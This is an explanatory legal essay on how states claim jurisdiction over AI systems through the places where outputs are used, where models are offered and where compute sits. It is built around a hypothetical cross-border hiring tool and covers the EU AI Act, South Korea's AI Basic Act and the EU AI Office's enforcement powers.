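# Regulating AI by where its outputs are used, where it is offered, or where it is trained

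## Three ways a country can claim authority over an AI system

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful power to make and enforce rules. Artificial intelligence complicates it because the company that builds a model, the machines that run it, the business that uses it and the people it affects are often in different countries. To regulate such a system, a government needs some fact that ties it to the government's own territory or nationals. That fact is a jurisdictional hook, which *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines as a legal basis for claiming authority over matters that would otherwise fall outside a state's authority. Existing and proposed AI laws rely mainly on three such facts: someone uses the system's results in the country, someone offers the model or system there, or the chips that train or run it are there.

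An AI system can be trained, offered and used in different countries. In a hypothetical case, an American company trains a model in a data centre in Texas, runs it on servers in Norway and licenses it to a firm in Singapore, which has used it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer in Berlin sends the firm a batch of applications and receives a ranked list. One applicant, who lives in Spain, is ranked near the bottom and doesn't get an interview.

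### From chips to an output

The chain behind that list starts with chips. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, trace most chip design to American companies such as Nvidia and most manufacturing to Asian ones such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Other companies build the chips into servers in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. Because chips are physical objects, they are always in some country, and customs officers can stop them at a border.

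Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. It also happens in a physical location. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that existing rules on computing power are based on the assumption that this computation is costly and geographically concentrated. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States and much of the rest is in China. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, have rented much of their computing from cloud companies rather than owning the data centres, so a single training run can involve a developer from one country and a data-centre operator from another.

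Training produces a file of parameters, also called weights, that is hard to tie to one place. Anyone who holds the file can copy it to another continent in hours. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes moving a model between jurisdictions as trivial, even though the legality of its training or use may differ between them. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may have thousands of copies and no list of where they are.

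But a model can answer a question only if a copy of its weights is on a particular machine. Hosting therefore happens in a particular place, but the host can change it. The American company could move its service from Norway to Finland, and the Singapore firm might not notice, because it never holds the weights. Developers commonly sell access through an application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers, and they charge by the amount of text processed. Some hosting does not need a data centre because, as Ansari points out, developers can now compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware.

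The Singapore firm built the ranking tool itself. Its address, staff and bank account have a location even if its software does not. The ranked list is data and is no easier to locate than the weights, but the employer who acts on it is in Berlin, and the person who misses out on an interview is in Spain.

Regulators usually sort the firms in such a chain by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. One company can be both. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which does research, supplies models to other businesses and runs its own chatbot. In the hiring case, different firms hold the two roles. The American company knows how it trained the model but may never learn of the Berlin job, while the employer knows about the job but nothing about the training.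 *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this as normal in AI supply chains, where no single actor has a complete picture. A country whose law reaches only one of these firms may therefore get only part of the information it needs.

### Making rules, hearing cases and enforcing

A country with a connection to an AI system may have authority to act in some ways but not others. International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers, and Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, stresses that different rules govern each. The power to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to people, property or conduct. The power to adjudicate is the authority to apply law through courts or tribunals. The power to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, for instance by seizing property or imprisoning someone.

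Prescription means making rules, such as a German law requiring bias tests for any tool that ranks applicants for German jobs, including tools that foreign firms run abroad. Adjudication means hearing legal claims. If a rejected applicant sued a Singapore company in Spain, a Spanish court would have to decide whether it could hear the case. Enforcement means acting to make people comply, such as sending German inspectors into a Norwegian data centre, and it is much more strictly limited. Oxman (2007) explains in *Jurisdiction of States* that a state may not send agents to arrest a person, restrain property or perform any other governmental act in another state's territory without that state's consent.

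This is why a country's power to enforce rules normally stops at its border, while its power to make them often does not. Foreign courts often apply another state's law in civil disputes, but Oxman notes that they rarely apply its administrative, criminal or tax law. A German regulator that fined the Singapore firm could not count on a Singapore court to collect the money. Making a rule for foreigners still has consequences, because it implies a threat of enforcement if they ever come within the country's reach. Other governments sometimes protest when a statute is enacted, even if it has not been enforced.

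Claiming authority over a data centre is also different from controlling it. Richardson and colleagues point out that the host country, the operator's home country and the home country of the users whose data is stored there may all claim authority over the same facility. Whether any of them can compel access or shut down a computation depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

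### Territory, nationality and effects

The oldest ground for making rules is territory. A state has jurisdiction over people, property and activities within its borders, whoever owns the property or carries out the activities. The next is nationality, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A company's nationality can be ambiguous. According to Oxman, some states look to the place of incorporation, others to the company's seat and some, for certain purposes, to the home of those who control it.

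An operator's nationality matters for AI because American companies often run data centres outside the United States. In a sample of 775 data-centre projects outside the country, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent when measured by investment value, which they used as a rough proxy for computing capacity. The estimate is rough because they could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. Norway was one of five countries in the sample with both American and Chinese operators. The servers in the hiring case might therefore fall under Norwegian law because of where they are and under American or Chinese law because of who runs them.

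The third ground is effects, meaning conduct abroad that causes harm at home. It grew out of the territorial principle. The classic authority is the Lotus case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. The French steamer Lotus had collided with a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the Lotus reached Constantinople. The court held that Turkey had broken no rule of international law, because the offence had taken effect aboard a Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish territory. They left states wide freedom to apply their laws to acts abroad, but barred them from exercising power on another state's soil. Turkey could arrest the officer because he had come ashore in Turkey.

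Lotus is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Later treaties reversed its result for collisions at sea, and Serdy (2026), who defends the decision, concedes that almost everyone now disapproves of it. Much of the criticism concerns the broad idea that states may do anything no rule forbids. The narrower idea that a state may act when part of an offence takes place on its territory remains more widely accepted.

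The Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to trade in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as the Alcoa case. A Canadian aluminium company had joined a cartel, organised through a Swiss corporation, whose members agreed in 1936 to count imports into the United States against their production quotas. The court held that a state may impose liability on foreigners for conduct abroad "that has consequences within its borders", but it read the American antitrust statute as covering only foreign agreements that were meant to affect imports and did affect them.

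That double condition would affect the two firms in the hiring case differently. The Singapore firm knows that its list is going to Berlin and intends it to influence a decision there. The American company may have had no customers in mind outside Singapore. A law that required intended effects would catch the Singapore firm far more easily than the American company, while a law that required only actual effects could catch both.

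How strong the effect must be is also open to argument. The Restatement, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, accepts jurisdiction over conduct with "a substantial effect" in a state's territory, as quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*. It also requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, which Ryngaert thinks needed further definition. Some territorial links may be too weak. Ryngaert's example is a foreign transaction whose only contact with the United States is that an American bank cleared the dollars. The link might also be too weak when a foreign company's query happens to pass through a server in Norway.

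Courts faced this difficulty with the internet before AI. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise on its auction service, although the servers were in the United States and the service was mainly addressed to users there. Oxman reports that American courts have generally looked for activity aimed at the place claiming jurisdiction. If availability alone were enough, a public chatbot would be subject to the law of every country with an internet connection. A targeting test is narrower, but it leaves out harms that a developer did not aim at anyone.

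### The output, deployment and compute hooks

Under the output hook, a country's law applies to an AI system when people use its results or feel their effects in that country, even if the system stays abroad. The legal basis is the effects doctrine, or ordinary territorial jurisdiction when the use itself takes place in the country.

The deployment hook applies when someone offers or uses a model or system in the country. Governments regulate imported toys and medicines in a similar way. A foreign manufacturer has to follow the local rules only if it wants to sell there. The legal basis is territorial, because the offer or use happens inside the country's borders.

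The compute hook applies when the chips or data centres that train or run a model are in the country or under its control. A country can claim authority over machines on its own soil based on territory, and over facilities its companies operate elsewhere based on nationality. A compute threshold, by contrast, imposes duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of the country in which they took place.

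Legislators often combine hooks. Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies to providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are established, and to deployers in the Union. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers when someone uses their system's output there. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 has a similar mixture (Texas Legislature, 2025). It covers people who promote, advertise or do business in Texas, make a product or service that Texans use, or develop or deploy an AI system in the state. The American company in the hiring case may be covered because it trained there, but "develop" is not quite a compute hook, because the company's engineers could all be in California, with only the chips in Texas.

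Applied to the hiring case, the three hooks point to five countries.

| Connecting fact | Country | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| The training run takes place in Texas | United States | Compute |
| The servers that run the model are in Norway | Norway | Compute |
| The American company licenses the model to a local firm, which uses it there | Singapore | Deployment |
| The employer uses the ranked list in Berlin | Germany | Output |
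| The list affects an applicant at home in Spain | Spain | Output |

Germany is absent from the deployment row because the employer bought a list, not access to the AI system. If the Singapore firm instead gave the employer a login and let it rank the candidates itself, the firm would be offering an AI system in Germany and the deployment hook would apply there too. The EU's output rule is partly a response to this kind of outsourcing, which *Recital 22* of the EU AI Act gives as an example.

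The two output rows can also point to different countries. Germany and Spain are both in the EU, so the difference may not matter for EU law here. If the job were in London, however, the applicant's home would be the only link to the EU. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, argues that the location of the affected person should usually not decide where an output is used. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, list the meaning of "used" among the questions that still need careful interpretation.

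Several countries can have a valid claim at once, and four tests help to show how strong each claim is in practice. The first is whom the claim reaches. Norway's claim covers the data-centre operator and the company running the model, but gives Norway little power over the firm that designed the ranking. The second is timing. The United States can set conditions before the model exists, whereas Germany, whose claim rests on outputs, has to wait until somebody uses one. The third is how easily firms can avoid the claim. The American company could do so by moving its servers, and the Singapore firm by turning away European clients. The fourth is enforcement. Germany can fine the employer in Berlin for breaking German law, but it can collect from the Singapore firm only if that firm has money or business within Germany's reach, or if the authorities in Singapore help.

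## Laws that apply because an AI system's output is used in the country

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act is a broad output-based rule. It applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The Act can therefore cover a foreign company that has no office, server or customer in the EU. In the hiring case, this clause brings the Singapore firm under the Act. The EU amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but left this clause unchanged.

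### Who and what the clause covers

The Singapore firm is a deployer because it runs the tool under its own authority. The employer in Berlin may not be one, since it only reads the result. Without the clause, the Act might not apply to anyone responsible for the ranking.

The clause is harder to apply to providers. Under the Act, a developer becomes a provider only by placing its system on the market or putting it into service, and the Act defines both terms by reference to the Union. On a strict reading, a foreign developer that had done neither in the EU would not be a provider, and the clause's mention of providers would have no effect. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading. Article 2(3) also counts against it, because it exempts the military use of output from systems that nobody has marketed or put into service in the EU. That exemption is needed only if the Act would otherwise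 cover those systems, although it could cover them through their deployers alone.

The Act does not define output separately, but its definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A ranked list of applicants is a recommendation, an image is content, and a signal that turns down a cooling system is presumably a decision.

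As Bartylla points out, the clause covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(c) mentions only systems, while Article 2(1)(a), on supply to the EU market, mentions both. A model is a component, and it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts such as an interface, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The Act does not explain why the clause omits models, but one practical reason to do so is that whoever builds or runs a system is usually closer to its final use than the developer of the model inside it. If the clause covered models, the American company in the hiring case could fall under the Act whenever a customer of one of its customers sent a single result to Europe. Its duties as a model provider depend instead on whether it places the model on the EU market. If the company ran its own chatbot,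 however, that would be an AI system, and the clause could apply.

### The missing word "intended"

Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. According to Recital 22 of the AI Act, the output rule is meant to prevent circumvention and protect people in the EU. Its example is outsourcing like that in the hiring case, where a foreign operator runs a high-risk system on data from the EU and sends back only the result.

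The recital limits the rule to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", but the word "intended" does not appear in the article. The difference matters when output reaches the EU by accident. The court in the Alcoa case faced a similar choice between requiring intended effects and requiring only actual ones.

Bartylla traces the word "intended" to an operative provision that the European Parliament had proposed. In the final negotiations, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission moved it to the recital. They may still have wanted intention to count, or they may have deliberately kept it out of the binding text. Yusifli (2024), in *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, reads intention into the clause, describing the foreign employers it covers as those who intend to use AI systems on workers in the EU.

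It is also unclear whose intention would matter. Bartylla argues that it would have to be the deployer's or private user's, because providers generally do not care what happens to their systems' output. He thinks that knowing about the use in the EU should be enough. On that view, requiring intention would exclude few cases, since most deployers know where they are using a result, as the Singapore firm knows that its client is in Berlin.

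### Where an output is "used"

Bartylla separates two situations that the clause treats alike. In what he calls AI outsourcing, someone in the EU has a foreign firm run an AI system and send back the result. In AI offshoring, the organisation that wants the result runs the system itself, outside the EU. A company is offshoring if it runs an AI system at its headquarters abroad to screen applicants for a European job.

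For outsourcing, he proposes asking whether it would have counted as placing the AI system on the EU market if the foreign firm had supplied the system itself instead of the result. If so, the output is used in the EU. The Singapore firm's list easily meets this test, because the deployment hook would have applied if the firm had given the Berlin employer a login. The applicant's home in Spain doesn't matter for this test.

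Offshoring is harder because the output may never leave the company's headquarters. One solution is to ask whether the system puts someone in the EU at risk. Some lawyers describe the clause roughly in this way. The law firm Faegre Drinker, for example, applies it to an American or British company whose AI recruitment tool assesses candidates based in the EU. Bartylla rejects this as a general rule and puts three tests in its place:

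- If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is. A system that regulates the temperature of a server farm outside the EU is therefore not covered, even if its failure would cut off users in Europe.
- If another EU law covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the territorial scope of that law decides the question. Banking rules would do this for credit ratings, anti-discrimination law for employment decisions, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for many other uses of personal data.
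- If neither test applies, the output is used where the affected person is. This would cover systems subject to the Act's transparency rules, such as deepfake generators, and AI used in arbitration. Bartylla accepts that it gives the Act a very broad reach.

He relies mainly on the test that borrows from other EU laws. He argues that those laws already balance the protection of Europeans against the benefits of cross-border business. EU banking rules, for instance, exclude relationships that the customer initiated. If the location of the affected person were enough, a Spaniard who approached a foreign bank unprompted could bring the bank's credit-scoring system under the AI Act even though the banking rules did not apply. He also argues that the test makes the clause more predictable, since companies can look to rules they already know.

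Bartylla's remaining argument comes from the drafting history. Article 2(1)(g) extends the Act to affected persons in the EU, but the Parliament's version covered them only if someone had placed the system on the EU market or put it into service there. The final text lacks that limit, and Bartylla finds no evidence that the policy changed. This is his weakest argument, because negotiators who delete a limit may well want a broader rule.

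Two changes to the hiring case show how the approaches differ. Suppose a bank in Singapore uses the tool at its head office to fill a job in Berlin. Nobody in the EU receives the list, but the output is still used in the EU under Bartylla's test because EU anti-discrimination law would normally cover the job. Now suppose the job is in London, and the only link to the EU is that the applicant lives in Spain. The Act would apply under a rule based on the person at risk, but probably not under Bartylla's test, unless EU data protection or employment law applied to the London employer for another reason, such as a recruitment campaign aimed at people in Spain.

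Hiring involves both employment decisions and personal data, and anti-discrimination law and data protection law can have different territorial limits. Bartylla does not say which should prevail when they conflict. His test is also only a scholar's reading, which courts are free to ignore.

### Overbreadth and evasion

The best-known objection to the clause is that it applies to companies because of things they cannot control. Hickman and Harper, two lawyers at White & Case, illustrate this in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* with a British design company that uses a commercial image generator to make a logo for a Moroccan customer. The customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo to market its services there. On a literal reading, the Act applies to the design company because it is a deployer and the logo is content used in the EU.

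Hickman and Harper think the literal reading would cover the design company even if its contract had prohibited use of the logo in the EU and the customer broke the agreement. They conclude that every provider or deployer in the world is at risk of coming under the Act. The GDPR's reach, by contrast, generally depends on some activity aimed at people in the EU.

The design company in the example would have few duties, if any, which makes the example less alarming. The clause decides whether the Act applies, while other articles set the duties. A deployer of an image generator must disclose deepfakes, but a logo is hardly a deepfake.

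The provider of the image generator has a bigger problem, because it must build machine-readable marks into the system's output and cannot know which of its customers' images will end up in France. A company that sold its generator only in Japan might therefore have to mark every image or risk breaking EU law if a single unmarked one is used in the EU. Bartylla also sees this as unfair, because the person who uses the output triggers the rule but the provider bears most of the consequences. He argues that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires limits on rights to be proportionate, should protect a provider that has taken all reasonable steps, such as adding warnings to the system, to keep its output out of the EU.

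Narrowing the clause too far would make it easy to avoid. If it applied only to companies that offered their systems in the EU, the Berlin employer could escape the rules by buying lists instead of software. If it depended on the provider's intention, providers would have a reason not to ask where the results were going. Firms could also have a substantial financial incentive to avoid the rules. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. They catalogue ways firms could respond to the Act with "avoision", meaning conduct that stays within the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, but acknowledge that there was still little documentation of firms doing so.

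The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on Article 50, which contains the Act's transparency duties, apply those duties to some, but not all, foreign companies whose AI output is used in the EU. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the duties, although the authorities can assess each case. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that its content will circulate in the EU, but not if the content arrives through unforeseeable channels outside its control. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* reports an example from the guidelines, in which a non-European advertising company uses AI to create a celebrity avatar for adverts that will also run in the EU.

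A foreseeability test separates the difficult cases fairly well. The design company could not have foreseen the French office's use, and if its contract prohibited use in the EU, that use was also unauthorised. The Singapore firm cannot claim that use in the EU was unforeseeable, because it has a client in Berlin. The test answers much of the overbreadth objection while still covering the outsourcing that recital 22 describes.

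Some doubt remains about services with millions of users. The provider of a popular image generator can foresee that some images will reach the EU, even if it cannot predict which. Mishcon de Reya gives posting deepfakes on the internet as an example of foreseeable use, so a public post may be enough to bring a foreign business under the deployer's duty. A contractual ban on European use might not always protect a provider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which address a separate question, give little weight to terms of service that exclude a use if the provider's marketing promotes it. An authority could treat a ban on European use the same way if the provider did not mean it seriously.

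The Article 50 guidelines also have limited legal force. Even once adopted, they are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) made them applicable only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. By November 2026, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page described them as adopted and offered versions in most EU languages. The guidelines interpret the output clause only for the transparency duties. A court could apply the same foreseeability test to bans and high-risk rules, but the guidelines do not require it to.

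### When a person decides between the output and its use

A company could also try to avoid the clause by putting a person between the AI system and the EU. Yew and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the models run abroad and someone outside the EU uses their output to make a decision that affects people inside. The company could then argue that only a human decision had reached the EU. In the hiring case, the Singapore firm might employ a recruiter who looked at the ranking and sent a shortlist to Berlin under her own name. The shortlist would still depend on the AI, particularly if she rarely changed the order. Yew and colleagues note that people tend to rely too much on AI advice and often pass on its errors and biases.

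Ordinary software could play the same part. In another of their examples, several AI models outside the EU label the speech, images and sound in a video. A simple rule-based program, also outside the EU, merges the labels into one tag. People in the EU then use the tag to search for videos. The company could argue that these people are using the program's output, not the AI's.

The Act counts recommendations as output, and a recommendation normally leaves the decision to someone else. So a person making the final choice cannot be enough to put the AI's output outside the Act's scope. But that person's involvement might change where the output is used. If the recruiter reads the ranking in Singapore, one could argue that she uses it there and that only her decision reaches Berlin. Recital 22 counts against this argument, because accepting it would let a company avoid the rule by employing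 one person abroad.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. In hiring, the test is whether the system materially influences the decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool may be high-risk if it heavily influences which candidates advance, even when a recruiter is formally responsible for the choice. But the draft's general principles cover only classification and do not interpret the output clause, so the Singapore firm could accept that its tool is high-risk and still deny that anyone uses its output in the EU.

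The Article 50 guidelines contain a standard that might also work for the output clause. Providers must tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and a human intermediary can make the interaction indirect. Gleiss Lutz reports that someone must actually have reviewed the particular output and sent it, and that the possibility of review is not enough. This standard would distinguish a recruiter who assessed the applications herself from one who forwarded the AI's ranking. The Commission has not extended it to the output clause, however, and even a careful recruiter might still be using the AI's recommendation.

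### Which duties apply now

The clause currently brings foreign companies under the Act's bans and transparency rules, but not under most of its rules for high-risk systems. These cover AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and education, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. DLA Piper sets out the new timetable.

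| Rule | Who must follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclosing deepfakes, some public-interest texts, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
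| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Public authorities have longer. For high-risk systems intended for their use, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

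Because of the postponement, the Singapore firm in the hiring case has few duties under the Act until December 2027, even though the clause already covers it. The high-risk rules will require risk management, suitable data, technical records and human oversight, which are the protections most likely to help an applicant whom the tool has ranked unfairly. Until those rules apply, the applicant must rely mainly on other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law.

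If the firm added a chatbot to interview applicants, it would have to design the chatbot so that applicants knew they were dealing with AI. If it added a feature that analysed applicants' faces to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation, it would break one of the bans. Bartylla gives a similar example, a foreign dating app with users in the EU that sorts people by prohibited biometric categories before matching them. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of the transparency duties it is €15 million or 3 per cent.

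There is little sign yet of how authorities will use the clause. Neither Mishcon de Reya nor William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, both from July 2026, mentions a case of an authority relying on it. The bans had applied for more than a year by then, but the transparency duties had not yet started. Many national authorities were also unprepared. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing, according to which only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points by March 2026, although the deadline had been August 2025. In Germany, which would be the natural place to enforce the Act against the Singapore firm, the government adopted an enforcement bill in February 2026, but it was still going through the legislature when Gleiss Lutz described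 the new duties.

### South Korea's effects clause

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a simpler rule. Article 4 applies the Act to acts abroad that affect the South Korean market or users in the country, so an authority does not have to identify an output and decide where somebody used it. The clause also has no exception for general-purpose models. The Act covers both companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services using it, so the American company in the hiring case would not be exempt simply because it supplied a model and not a finished system.

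The word "users" narrows the clause. The Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service. It separately defines an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects, and Article 4 does not mention affected persons. If the Singapore firm sold its ranking to an employer in Seoul, the employer would be a user and the Act would apply. If a London employer used the tool to reject an applicant who lived in Seoul, the applicant would be an affected person but not a user, so the South Korean government would have to show an effect on the domestic market. Bartylla reaches a similar result for the applicant in Spain, but by different reasoning.

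A broad effects clause also raises the overbreadth problem, because the text contains no requirement that the foreign company intended or foresaw the effect. South Korea deals with part of the problem by placing one of its main duties for foreign companies only on larger ones. An AI company without an address or place of business in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any of these thresholds in the Act's enforcement decree:

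- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won, or very roughly $700 million, in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or about $7 million, in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year.

The representative is the government's contact in the country on matters such as safety measures and whether a system counts as "high-impact", the Korean equivalent of high-risk. Failing to appoint one carries a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

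Article 22 of the EU Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative before they make a system available on the EU market, whatever their revenue or number of users. A provider may therefore not need one if only its output reaches the EU. South Korea's thresholds create a different gap, because they limit who must appoint a representative but not who must obey the Korean Act. If the Singapore firm were small, it could owe duties under Korean law for the ranking it sold in Seoul without having a representative in South Korea.

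## Laws that apply because a model is offered in the country

The output rule in the EU AI Act leaves out general-purpose models, so the Act covers their developers through its rule on models offered in the EU instead. Whether the American company in the hiring case has duties for its model therefore depends on whether and how the model reached Europe.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

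Under the Act, placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The EU took these terms from its law on physical products, but a model, unlike a toy, can be supplied to customers in Berlin without leaving a server in Norway.

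The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal with this by example. A developer places a model on the market when, for the first time, it does any of the following:

- gives customers in the EU access through an application programming interface (API) or a cloud service;
- uploads the weights to a public repository for download in the EU;
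- copies the model onto a customer's own machines or delivers it as a physical copy;
- builds the model into a chatbot or mobile app that is available in the EU.

The European Commission also includes some uses inside a company, which matter mainly for unreleased models. The download example has the widest reach, because a developer that posts its weights on a public site may have no European customers, contracts or revenue. The Commission says the provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, or a company that had someone else develop it and then marketed it, and not the owner of the site.

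Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documents, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before placing the model on the market. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce that risk. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

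These conditions let the EU influence what developers do long before a sale. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) argue in *Global AI Governance Overview* that if OpenAI trained a model on a pirate website in Ukraine, it would be barred from selling its services in the EU. They overstate the point, since they rely on the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the copyright policy is compulsory, and a developer has to settle it before training a model, wherever that happens.

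Like the Article 50 guidelines, these are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) treats them as valuable because the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### When a developer excludes the EU and another firm brings the model in

Suppose the American company has never offered its model in Europe, and the Singapore firm sells the Berlin employer a login to the ranking tool instead of a list. Under the guidelines, the model enters the EU market with the tool, and the American company becomes the model's provider even though it dealt only with a customer in Singapore.

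The company can avoid this result by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover the model's distribution and use in the EU and its integration into systems meant for the EU. If the Singapore firm still sells its tool in Berlin, it becomes the provider of both the model and the tool. The Commission aims for every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act.

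The Singapore firm would struggle to do what the Act then requires. It would have to summarise training data it had never seen and, if the model posed systemic risk, assess the model's dangers without holding its weights. A sensible firm would pick another model, so the rule probably works more as a deterrent than as a way of getting information. A developer with no European business also loses nothing by adding a clause to its licence that moves its legal duties to its customers.

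Not every exclusion would meet the Commission's standard. Meta does not license the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2 to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, but this restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the model. An American firm could build the model into an app and sell it to Europeans without breaching Meta's terms, so Meta has probably not excluded integration clearly enough. The Chinese company Tencent goes further with several of its Hunyuan models, whose licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

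A firm can also become a provider by modifying someone else's model. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm would have to use more than 10²⁵ of its own. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large at present. When a European firm downloads a model and adapts it for its own customers, the original developer therefore usually remains the model's provider, wherever it is based.

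### The AI Office's powers

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission uses that power through its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Office to act. Since 2 August 2026 it has had three main powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as a sequence of escalating steps:

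- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or to the source code.
- Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk or take the model off the market.

Before the second or third step, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules.

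The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same ceiling applies to providers that ignore information requests or refuse access. Christoph reports a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for these providers, but *Article 101* of the Act contains no such tier. Before fining a provider, the Commission must hear it and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

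Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the Office can keep a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that it cannot and that "the height of the EU AI Office's powers is the ability to impose fines". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) report that it can.

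The text gives some support to both. *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", and Article 101 lets it fine a provider for failing to carry out a requested measure. The recital accompanying Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also lists withdrawal requests among the ways of enforcing the Act. Scannell is therefore wrong if he means that the Office has no legal say over whether a model stays on sale, but he is right that it cannot remove the model itself. National authorities have a more direct power over high-risk systems. Under *Article 83*, they restrict, prohibit or recall a system themselves if its provider leaves certain formal failings uncorrected.

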